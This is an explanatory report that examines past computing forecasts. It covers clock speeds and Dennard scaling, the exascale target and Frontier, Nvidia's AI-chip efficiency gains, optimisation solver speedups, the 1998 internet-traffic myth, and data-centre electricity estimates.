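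Clock speeds had also grown faster than Dennard's rules allowed. A cycle must last long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of gates, and designers shortened that chain by splitting each instruction into more steps. A cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 standard gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. This raised clock speeds roughly fourfold, on top of the gain from faster gates. It could not be repeated, because a cycle needs at least a few gates to do anything useful.

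Adjusted for improvements in manufacturing, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as Intel's 1989 i486 but used 23 times as much power. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip, and processors were approaching that limit by the early 2000s.

Intel recognised the problem soon after making its forecasts. In November 2001, it announced a new transistor design to address "critical power issues", which it said the industry had only recently begun to identify (Intel, 2001). By September 2004, it was promoting chips with two or more processor cores, which do more work per cycle without a faster clock (Intel, *Keynote Transcript*). The 2009 roadmap forecast that clock speeds would at most double each decade.

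Transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the counts could grow for decades only because the heat per unit area stayed constant, and that chips would otherwise have melted. This explains the period up to the mid-2000s well. Since then, designers have kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds down, using better cooling and leaving parts of the chip idle.

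### The exascale forecast

An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) FLOP per second. In 2008, Roadrunner became the first computer to reach 10¹⁵, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked whether engineers could build a machine 1,000 times as fast by 2015. DARPA set a power limit of 20 megawatts because electricity would be a large part of the running cost. At 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 20 megawatts for a year costs about $19 million.

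A supercomputer's speed is the number of its arithmetic units multiplied by the speed of each. *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), an article from OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that houses the first exascale machine, gives the requirement as a billion units each doing a billion calculations a second. Because clock speeds had stalled, almost all of the growth had to come from adding units. In 2009, most large programs split their work into fewer than 10,000 parallel parts, and the record was about 100,000. Geist, an Oak Ridge computer scientist, recalls serious concern at the time that exascale machines might not be possible.

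The DARPA study, which Peter Kogge led, treated power as the main problem. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares the study's projections with what happened. The study's most aggressive design used 664 million arithmetic units running at 1.5 GHz, and would have needed 67 megawatts. That is 14.9 billion FLOP per joule, 3.4 times less than the 50 billion required to stay within the 20-megawatt limit, even with the 2013 technology that the study assumed.

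In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine on the public rankings to reach exascale. It ran at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (Kothe 2023, *Exascale Reflections*), and its measured efficiency implies a power draw of about 21 megawatts. It reached exascale seven years later than DARPA's goal and four years later than the date Kogge and Dally get by extending the earlier trend in record speeds.

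| Machine | Speed (10¹⁸ FLOP per second) | Efficiency (billion FLOP per joule) | Power | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA target for 2015 | 1 | 50 | 20 MW | |
| 2008 study's design | 1 | 14.9 | 67 MW | 224,000 |
| Summit (2018) | 0.14 | 14.7 | 9.8 MW | 28,000 |
| Frontier (2022) | 1.1 | 52.2 | 21 MW | 38,000 |

Better energy efficiency made up the shortfall. Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer from 2018, was as efficient as the 2008 design, so a machine 6.7 times as large would have reached exascale four years before Frontier. It would have used about 67 megawatts, costing $65 million a year at the same electricity price. Nobody built it, and exascale wasn't reached until better chips were available. Frontier is 7.6 times as fast as Summit because it is 3.6 times as efficient and uses 2.1 times as much power, though it has only 1.4 times as many main chips.

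Those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Kogge and Dally credit the study with correctly predicting flat clock speeds, nearly a billion simultaneous operations and the large amount of energy needed to move data. It did not predict how many arithmetic units each core would have, or that engineers would be able to cool 500-watt chips.

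The study's goals also included a thousandfold gain in memory and in the speed of moving data, but Frontier fell far short of both. It has less than a tenth as much memory relative to its speed as Roadrunner had. The ranking uses a test that solves a large system of linear equations and needs little memory per calculation, but programs that need more memory gained much less. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier reached the exascale goals for work that depends mainly on arithmetic, but not for work that depends on memory.

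They also considered another thousandfold gain, to 10²¹ FLOP per second by 2036, and judged it infeasible at reasonable power. Even if the energy per calculation fell from 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 2 or 3, the arithmetic alone would need 2 to 3 gigawatts, the output of two or three large nuclear reactors.

### How Nvidia's AI chips became 1,000 times faster

Over the same years, Nvidia's GPUs improved much faster on AI work than supercomputers did on scientific work. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) reports that the speed of a single Nvidia chip running a trained AI model rose from about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion in the early 2020s, a thousandfold gain in about ten years, or a doubling every year. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split the gain into four factors. He updated the breakdown in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024)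 with the next chip, Blackwell, which packages two pieces of silicon as one GPU.

| Factor | Chips to 2022 | Chips to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Silicon area | | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The 2012 chip stored each number in 32 bits, which graphics needed. Neural networks can work with much less precision, so Nvidia moved to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. The work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length, so halving the length can cut the energy to as little as a quarter. Nvidia's 4-bit format also stores a shared scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

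Specialised instructions reduce the energy a chip uses on overhead for each calculation. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on a common manufacturing process, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for one multiplication and addition. Later chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. One such instruction does 128 operations, and its overhead uses 22% as much energy as its arithmetic.

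Dally attributes a threefold gain in performance per watt to the move from 28-nanometre to 4-nanometre manufacturing. The spacing of the wires shrank by a little less than a factor of three. The sevenfold ratio between 28 and 4 overstates the improvement because these names no longer correspond to a physical size.

Many of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are close to zero. With a technique called sparsity, engineers can set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the rest, and the chip then skips the zeros. This doubles the speed only for networks trimmed to that pattern.

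These factors multiply to the right total, but that total compares operations of different precision, which were 32-bit in 2012, 8-bit in 2022 and 4-bit in 2024. Without the shorter number formats, the thousandfold gain would be about 63-fold. Physicists who need 64-bit numbers do not benefit from the shorter formats.

The breakdown also leaves out electricity. Dally's 2024 slides list a 5,000-fold gain in performance and a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so the newer GPU uses about four times as much power. The factors other than silicon area multiply to 2,400. Dally describes all of them as ways of saving energy, so efficiency should have risen by the same amount, about twice what he reports. The gains probably overlap, or some of the individual estimates are too high.

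### Gains that can happen only once

Specialised instructions contributed a 12.5-fold gain but can add little more. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the remaining overhead at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

Number formats can still be shortened, but there is less room than before. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would reach one bit. By Dally's accounting, the first two halvings each gave a fourfold gain and the third gave a twofold gain. He said in the talk that going from 32 bits to 16 "was really easy" and that the step after 4 bits will be harder, though he still expected several more doublings.

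A chip can skip more zeros only if networks keep working with fewer weights. Packaging two pieces of silicon as one GPU doubles the speed but also roughly doubles the silicon and power, so it doesn't make the computing more efficient. Nvidia can add more pieces, but each one needs more silicon and power. The manufacturing process is the only factor in the list that has improved steadily over generations, and its threefold gain in 12 years is only about 10% a year.

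The big jumps in Nvidia's record coincide with new features. *RTX 5090* (Blackstein, 2025) dates block-multiplying hardware to 2017, sparsity to 2020, 8-bit numbers to 2022 and the 4-bit format to 2024. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an Nvidia article, reports that engineers must invent new techniques for each new processor, whereas a generation earlier they could rely on smaller transistors. The smooth annual doubling therefore consists mostly of separate inventions, and extrapolating it means assuming that Nvidia will keep finding more. Nvidia has done so for more than a decade, so when one factor is exhausted, that is weak evidence that the total will stop growing.

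Gains have continued into 2026, though more slowly. Nvidia's Rubin performs about 17 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, 3.4 times as many as Blackwell's 5 × 10¹⁵. In 4-bit arithmetic, counting the operations that sparsity skips, the gain is about 2.5 times. The earlier pace of doubling every year would have given a fourfold gain in the two years between the chips. In his 2024 slides, Dally expects about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, which would take about four years at the average pace since 2012.

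## Faster computers and better algorithms in optimisation software

The clock-speed forecasts covered only hardware, but the time a computer takes to solve a problem also depends on its software. Speed gains from both are unusually well documented for optimisation software, and people often cite them as proof that the two multiply.

A linear program is the problem of finding the lowest-cost plan within a set of limits, when the costs and limits are simple sums. For example, a parcel company might need to decide how many parcels to send along each route, given what its vans can carry. Software that finds the best plan is called a solver. George Dantzig invented the oldest method, simplex, in 1947. It treats the possible plans as points in a many-sided solid and moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is cheaper. Interior-point methods, which became practical after 1984, move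 through the inside of the solid instead.

In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers. For example, a company can't open half a depot. The solver first ignores this rule. If the cheapest plan includes half a depot, the solver splits the problem into one version with the depot open and one with it closed, and solves both. It drops a version when even the fractional plan for that version costs more than a whole-number plan already found. Each split can lead to two more, so the work can grow exponentially, and most improvements aim to reduce the number of splits.

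Solvers for these problems can be compared on speed alone because they must all reach the same optimal value. Companies have sold numbered releases since the late 1980s, and some old copies still run. Researchers can therefore measure the gain from software by running two releases on one machine, and the gain from hardware by running one release on two machines.

### The 43-million-fold speedup

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the solver companies CPLEX and Gurobi, made the best-known measurements of these speedups. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reported that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms for linear programs became 3,300 times faster and machines 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of 5.3 million times. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, explained that the algorithm figure compares the simplex method of 1988 with the fastest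 of three methods in 2004.

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president published an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel that became famous. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

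The 82-year figure appears to have been calculated by multiplying a run of 29.8 days by 1,000. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, lists runs of a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, all on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4. The run with the 1988 release of CPLEX, started in November 2002, took 29.8 days. The 1997 release took 1.5 hours and the 2003 release took 59.1 seconds, 43,500 times faster than the 1988 release. A 1988 computer probably couldn't have held the model in memory. Even in 1999, the largest linear program that fitted on Bixby's test machine had 1.7 million variables, according to Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*.

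The example is also unusual, because its gain from algorithms was 13 times Bixby's average for nearly the same years. Large models tend to gain most. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average across 677 linear programs, but more than 20 times faster on those with over 500,000 constraints. Nobody would have tried to solve a model this large in 1988, so developers had little reason to make the software fast at that size. All three releases used Dantzig's simplex method, so the entire gain came from carrying it out better.

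### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues measured progress over the next two decades, using several companies' solvers. For each problem, they compared the fastest of three solvers from 2000–2003 with the fastest of five from 2017–2020. They took most of the linear programs from public benchmarks and the mixed-integer ones from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library. They left out problems that were too easy to give useful timings, and mixed-integer problems that the new solvers couldn't solve in six hours.

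Newer hardware alone made an unchanged solver from 2000 run 21 times faster on average across 33 linear programs, when a modern desktop was compared with an old Pentium III. The speedups ranged from 16 to 47 times. A test with a different method also showed a speedup of about 20 times, but this halved when the desktop was busy with other work.

On the modern desktop, the new software was about nine times faster than the old on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying by 20 for the faster hardware gives total gains of 180-fold and 1,000-fold.

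These averages cover only the problems that both generations of solvers solved within a day, which were 56 of the 60 linear programs but 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs. The old solvers all failed on the same 149 of the 240 problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, even with 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on each of those 149.

Koch and colleagues advise against converting that result into a speedup, because the answer depends on how they score unfinished runs. Counting each one as the full time limit gives a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting it as 100 times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125. Extra computing alone helped little, since giving the old programs 12 times as long, 24 hours instead of two, let them solve only 14 more problems.

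### Did progress slow down?

The table compares the two periods. Bixby's figures for mixed-integer programs cover 1991 to 2007.

| Factor | Bixby's gain | Per year | Koch's gain, 2001–2020 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1,600× | 1.59× | 20× | 1.16× |
| Linear programming algorithms | 3,300× | 1.66× | 9× | 1.12× |
| Both together | 5.3 million× | 2.63× | 180× | 1.30× |
| Mixed-integer algorithms | 29,000× | 1.90× | 50× | 1.22× |

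A forecaster who extended the 1988–2004 trends for linear programs over 20 years would have predicted a speedup of about 250 million times, but Koch and colleagues measured a speedup of 180 times. The forecast would have been about 500 times too high for computers and 2,800 times too high for algorithms. Both factors slowed at about the same time, so the two errors multiplied. Clock speeds stalled, and Bixby reported no significant improvement in linear programming algorithms between 2004 and about 2015. Simplex methods then became about three times faster on large models by 2022.

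For mixed-integer programs, much of the apparent slowdown comes from how speedups were measured. Bixby ran 12 releases of CPLEX on almost 1,900 real-world models, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds, and multiplied the speedups between consecutive releases to get a 29,000-fold gain. Lodi (2010), cited by Koch and colleagues, compared the first and last of these releases directly, apparently on much the same models, and found only a 68-fold gain.

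Both calculations would give the same result on a fixed set of models. But Bixby excluded models from a comparison if neither release could solve them. A model that stayed unsolved until 1998 counted only from then on, so by multiplying the speedups, he implicitly assumed that earlier releases had sped it up as much as the models they could solve. Lodi's figure errs in the other direction and understates the speedup, because the 1991 release solved only 15% of the models within the time limit and he counted each unfinished run as if it had finished at the limit.

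Lodi's 68-fold gain over 16 years averages 1.30 times a year. Koch's 37-fold and 335-fold gains, measured by a similar method with shorter and longer time limits, average 1.20 and 1.34 times a year. Measured this way, mixed-integer algorithms improved at a similar rate in both periods. Published figures vary widely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the gain since the early 2000s, including hardware, at between three and six orders of magnitude.

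Some of the early gains cannot be repeated. The largest jump in Bixby's series, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers added methods that mathematicians had published over the previous 30 years but commercial solvers had ignored. On a logarithmic scale, that release accounts for more than a fifth of the 16-year gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compares progress in AI models with progress in solvers, warns that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains because he ran the solver company Gurobi.

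### How much algorithms differ

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that the 2010 council based its broad claim about algorithms on linear solvers alone. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They estimated progress from published formulas for how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, without running any programs.

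About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a new algorithm made the number of steps grow much more slowly with problem size, where it had previously grown exponentially. Most of the large gains came in rare jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. Progress in solvers looks smoother partly because Bixby averaged over many problems.

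| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

A better algorithm saves more steps on a larger problem. If a new method needs about *n* log₂ *n* steps and the old one needed *n*², the new one is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. Faster computers let people attempt larger problems, which increases the speedup from the same algorithm. The algorithm factor therefore grows partly because the hardware factor does.

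### Do the two gains multiply?

The blog post *Moore's law squared* (2012) captures the popular view of the solver record in its title, and assumes that better hardware speeds up all methods by about the same amount. The published products of hardware and software gains can't test this assumption, because Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain with old software and the software gain on a new machine, and those two gains multiply to the total by definition. A test would have to check whether new software beats old software by the same factor on an old machine, but Koch and colleagues note that modern solvers won't run on one.

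In 2015, Bixby estimated that better algorithms had made mixed-integer optimisation software over 1.1 million times faster since 1991. He also estimated that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. The second figure appears to be calculated rather than measured, and it would hold only if the new software kept its whole advantage on the old machine.

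*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old and new programs on old and new computers. The programs, which are related to optimisation software, check whether a long list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Programs from 2019 running on 1999-era hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. At least in that field, much of the gain from better software didn't depend on modern hardware.

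The performance of solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs depends on their hardware. In the 1960s, one computer that ran them could store data only on tape, so the software had to follow each branch to its end before trying another, which was very inefficient. The next generation of computers made better search orders possible. In 2008, researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. CPLEX first solved it in 2009, taking 139 days while it moved data to and from disk. A machine with two terabytes of memory and 88 cores later solved it in 16.5 hours.

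More processor cores mainly help interior-point methods, because each step of the simplex method depends on the previous one. Koch and colleagues ran the new solvers on one thread and on eight and kept the faster time, but they measured the gain from hardware on a single thread. Their gain from algorithms therefore includes some of the gain from extra cores. They describe hardware and algorithms as now partly "non-synergistic", because better algorithms reduce the number of branches, while extra cores mainly help by working on many branches at once. The old solvers solved two of the 339 mixed-integer problems without branching, and the new ones solved 25 that way.

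Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that algorithmic progress depends on hardware, because researchers have many ideas for algorithms and need better hardware to find out which ones work. If so, algorithms for parallel computers should have kept improving after clock speeds stalled. Linear programming fits this prediction fairly well, because the simplex method made little progress for a decade while parallel methods advanced.

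### Graphics processors since 2025

First-order methods are the clearest recent example of algorithms whose value depends mostly on the machine. Each step consists mostly of multiplying a large table of numbers by a list of numbers, which suits GPUs, but the methods need many steps. Hans Mittelmann has published independent solver benchmarks since the 1990s and updated them in 2026. In Mittelmann (2019), *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a first-order solver on an ordinary processor averaged 421 seconds across 65 linear programs, 17 times as long as the best solver tested on that processor. A related first-order solver on a GPU averaged 41 seconds, less than twice as long as that best solver.

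The table lacks the best-known commercial solvers. In 2018, Gurobi advertised large leads over its rivals based on 99 of the 240 problems in a benchmark, and later apologised. IBM and FICO then withdrew their solvers from Mittelmann's tests, and his latest tables for linear programs leave out Gurobi too.

*On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) reports that one GPU solver was 1.9 times faster than Gurobi across 49 problems. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming*, Baicev, Park and colleagues (2026) run several versions of a method at once on the same problem and stop when one finishes, which makes their solver up to five times faster than a single version. On small and medium problems, a GPU can run 16 versions in little more time than it needs for one, while a machine that ran them one after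 another would take up to 16 times as long per step.

First-order methods usually give less accurate answers. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, cites average errors of about 10⁻⁴ for them and 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex on one benchmark. Rothberg, who works at Gurobi, also observes that better solvers lead people to build larger models, which uses up some of the time saved.

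GPUs have helped less with mixed-integer programs. In Mittelmann's 2026 test on 233 problems, Nvidia's solver running on a GPU found a valid solution for 225, and a composite of commercial solvers found one for 227. But Nvidia's solver proved that its solution was optimal for only 57 problems, compared with 180 for the composite.

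## Internet traffic and the electricity used by computing

Faster computers and better algorithms reduce the resources each calculation needs, but they don't determine how many calculations people will run, how much data they will send or how much electricity the machines will use. Forecasters have usually estimated these by multiplying growth in demand by a yearly gain in efficiency. Several well-known forecasts made between 1998 and 2015 were far too high. In 2020, researchers showed that the electricity use of data centres had barely changed over an eight-year period, but by then it had started to rise quickly.

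### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998, the US Commerce Department announced that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, the Associated Press reported. At that rate, traffic would multiply by about 12.6 each year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later traced the claim to its source in a message to a mailing list for network operators (Odlyzko 2010, *off-topic*). The department had credited UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, and cited a white paper from the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

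The figure had been roughly right for a short time. Odlyzko's estimates for the backbones, the main long-distance links of the US internet, rise from 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, a 92-fold increase, or a doubling about every 110 days. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) found that traffic was by then growing about 100% a year, or doubling each year. They noted that Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996, just as the unusually fast growth ended.

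The table compares the estimates in Odlyzko (2002), *Bytes and bits*, with a forecast that starts from the 1996 figure and doubles every 100 days.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
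| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

The forecast for the end of 2001, 470 million terabytes a month, was 7,000 to 12,000 times too high. Dividing it by the US population would have exposed the problem in 1998. The result is about 1.6 terabytes per person a month, roughly 90 times the amount a household modem of the time could carry running day and night (about 18 gigabytes).

UUNET's engineers may not have made the mistake. Yu (2010), a former UUNET employee, objected in the same mailing-list discussion that forecasting one network's growth from its own records is different from forecasting the whole internet's growth without solid data. If so, the mistake was made by people who applied one company's figure, from a short period, to every network and to later years.

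Coffman and Odlyzko also forecast that data would overtake voice calls on US long-distance networks around 2002 if traffic kept doubling yearly. Voice calls came to about 53,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, and internet traffic alone probably reached that level about a year later. Growth later slowed, and Odlyzko put it at 50–60% a year in 2008, according to CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008). The post objects that he counted only public data while traffic was moving to private links, and cites another estimate of 50–100%.

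### The fibre glut

Telecoms companies built for the faster rate. The capacity of an optical cable route equals the number of glass strands times the data each can carry. In the 1990s, engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own stream of data. A company could then raise the capacity of strands it had already buried by changing the equipment attached to them.

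*The Economist* estimated in 2003 that the amount of fibre in the ground had grown fivefold between 1998 and 2001 and the capacity of each strand 100-fold. Total capacity therefore grew 500-fold, while demand quadrupled. By Odlyzko's estimates, demand grew eightfold over those three years, so the ratio of capacity to demand still rose about 60-fold.

Companies could meet demand by laying more fibre or by increasing the capacity of each strand. With traffic doubling every year, a 100-fold gain per strand would have covered more than six years of growth without new fibre. The same construction would have seemed cautious if traffic were doubling every 100 days, because the whole 500-fold increase would have lasted only two and a half years. Companies that believed the Commerce Department's figure therefore had a reason to do both, and several did so along the same routes.

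Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, filed for bankruptcy in July after an accounting fraud came to light. It was the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time. Around 2003, only a tiny fraction of the network capacity was in use, according to Koomey's *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*. Odlyzko's 2002 slides list the claim that traffic doubles every three months among the "most destructive myths of the boom".

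### Half of the electricity grid

A similar claim spread about electricity. In May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills (reprinted in Mills and Lovins 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). They estimated that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes their arithmetic. They counted at least 100 million devices on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, for a total of 290 billion kilowatt-hours (290 terawatt-hours, or TWh), about 8% of US electricity. Computers and chips outside the internet raised the share to 13%, and Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that it would reach half within a decade.

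The first step multiplies the number of devices by the electricity each one uses. Dividing 290 billion kilowatt-hours by 100 million devices gives 2,900 kilowatt-hours per device, or a constant draw of about 330 watts all year. This average includes a share of the electricity used by servers and network equipment, but it is still high because many people switched their computers off at night.

The second step needs a growth rate, which the quoted passage doesn't give. If total electricity use had stayed the same, computing's use would have had to grow 14% a year to go from 13% to 50% of the total in ten years. If total use had grown only because of computing, computing's use would have had to grow 21% a year.

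In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) checked the inputs behind Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use. More than half of the total came from three categories of equipment, including mainframe computers that served the websites of large companies. They replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data where they could, and found that some of his figures were more than ten times too high. The corrected total was about an eighth of the original, or roughly 1% of US electricity use. They also objected to treating the internet's electricity use as a separate category, because companies buy PCs for many reasons and any rule for assigning part of a PC's electricity use to the internet is arbitrary.

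Koomey's *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) says that Mills's analysis rests on "demonstrably incorrect data and flawed logic" and describes how widely it had spread. The *American Scientist* columnist who searched for the source of the 8% figure found that every trail led back to Huber and Mills. Koomey also writes that the coal industry funded the studies, and that the same authors and funders revived the claims in 2005 and 2013.

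NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, compares the *Forbes* forecast with a study which estimated that data centres used about 2% of US electricity by 2010. The comparison is incomplete because Huber and Mills also counted PCs, networks and chip factories. But those other uses would have had to consume about 24 times as much as data centres for the total to reach half of US electricity.

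Huber and Mills did not accept that they had been wrong. Four years after their first article, they wrote on the Manhattan Institute's website that later research had confirmed their estimate, which they described as "well over 10%" for making and running chips and data networks. They pointed to rising electricity consumption, but total consumption can rise for many reasons, so it is poor evidence about computing's share.

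### Traffic times electricity per unit of traffic

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, made a more transparent forecast. Both worked for Huawei, which makes network equipment. For data centres, the buildings that house large numbers of servers, they multiplied two factors:

electricity = data traffic × electricity per unit of traffic

They took traffic growth from forecasts by the equipment maker Cisco, extended to 2030, and assumed that electricity use per unit of traffic would fall by a fixed percentage each year. From 2022 they lowered that annual reduction to 5% in every scenario, because they expected smaller gains from Moore's law. The table shows the multiplication for each scenario.

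| Data centres, 2010–2030 | Best | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in traffic | 57× | 76× | 111× |
| Yearly efficiency gain until 2021 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Total fall in electricity per unit | 9.5× | 5.1× | 2.8× |
| Growth in electricity use | 6× | 15× | 40× |
| Electricity in 2030 | 1,137 TWh | 2,967 TWh | 7,933 TWh |

Andrae and Edler forecast that communication technology, including data centres, networks, consumer devices and manufacturing, would use 8% of the world's electricity in 2030 in the best case, 21% in the expected case and 51% in the worst. They called the worst case for data centres "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic", and expected the outcome for the whole sector to lie between the best and expected cases.

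They checked one of their traffic figures, 58,000 exabytes (billion gigabytes) of mobile traffic a year. They multiplied numbers of devices by viewing time and video quality, and got 51,400. More than half came from about a billion tablets that would each play three-dimensional video in 8K, a very high resolution, for an hour and a half a day. The check shows what kind of use could produce that much traffic, but gives little reason to expect such use.

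The forecast started from data centre electricity use of between 189 and 199 TWh in 2010, which matches the 194 TWh found by later research. Its error was in the efficiency factor, which assumed gains of 15% a year in the best case. From 2010 to 2018, data centre traffic grew 11-fold and electricity use grew by 6%, so electricity per unit of traffic fell about 25% a year. Applying the best-case gain to the actual traffic would have given about 570 TWh for 2018, compared with a measured 205 TWh.

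Networks show the same pattern. *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission* (2017) reports that in developed countries the electricity needed to send a unit of data had halved about every two years since 2000, a fall of 29% a year. Andrae and Edler assumed that fixed networks would improve by 5–15% a year, although they cited Telecom Italia, an operator that had improved by more than 22% a year. In their expected case, all networks together use about 3,700 TWh in 2030. Network operators used 242 TWh in 2015, according to Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators*, and the International Energy Agency estimated that networks used 260–360 TWh in 2022.

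Electricity use always equals traffic multiplied by electricity per unit of data, but more traffic does not cause a proportional rise in electricity use. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that a network device's power draw depends on the number and speed of its ports, not on how much data passes through them. Sending more data through equipment that is already running therefore lowers the electricity per unit almost automatically. He calls it a common error to project future totals from past electricity per unit of data.

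The scenarios also pair the fastest traffic growth with the slowest efficiency gains. If anything, faster traffic growth should accompany faster efficiency gains, because cheaper capacity encourages people to send more data. DatacenterDynamics reports that Andrae has since lowered his projections and thinks the old figures are too high, but people still quote them out of context.

### Why electricity use barely rose from 2010 to 2018

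Researchers can estimate computing's electricity use without traffic data by counting the machines. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues did this in *Science* in February 2020, estimating how many servers, storage drives and network devices the world's data centres contained and how much electricity each used. They estimated that data centres' total use rose from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, about 1% of world electricity. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (separate programs or virtual computers running on servers) grew 6.5-fold.

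*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) compares other claims with its estimate of the electricity used by all the world's data centres. One estimate of the emissions from watching Netflix assumed that the data centres serving Netflix used 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times that total.

*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey 2020) gives three main reasons for the plateau. Servers and drives became more efficient. Operators adopted virtualisation, software that lets one server run many applications that each used to need a separate server. Most of the work also moved to very large facilities, which use much less electricity for cooling. Engineers measure the saving on cooling with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity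 went to the computing equipment.

| Quantity | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5× |
| Servers in use | 1.3× |
| Servers per instance | ÷5 |
| Electricity a server uses per calculation | ÷4 |
| PUE | ÷1.33 |
| Storage capacity | 26× |
| Electricity per unit of storage | almost ÷10 |
| Total electricity | 1.06× |

Multiplying all the server gains together gives the wrong answer. Dividing 6.5 by 5, 4 and 1.33 gives 0.24, which would mean that electricity use fell by three quarters. The fivefold and fourfold gains mostly describe the same improvement, because a new server that does more calculations for the same electricity can also host more instances. Counting only the fourfold gain and the PUE puts electricity use at 1.2 times its starting level, and counting only the fivefold gain and the PUE puts it at 0.98 times. Both are near the actual 1.06, even though the calculation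 leaves out storage and networks.

Some of these savings could be repeated more than others. Cooling has the clearest limit. US data centres had an average PUE of 1.45 in 2024, so removing all remaining overhead would cut their electricity use by 31%. Facilities built for AI are already at about 1.15, so they could save at most 13%. Moving work from a small facility to a large one also saves electricity only once, although in 2018 small, inefficient data centres still handled a good deal of work that could be moved.

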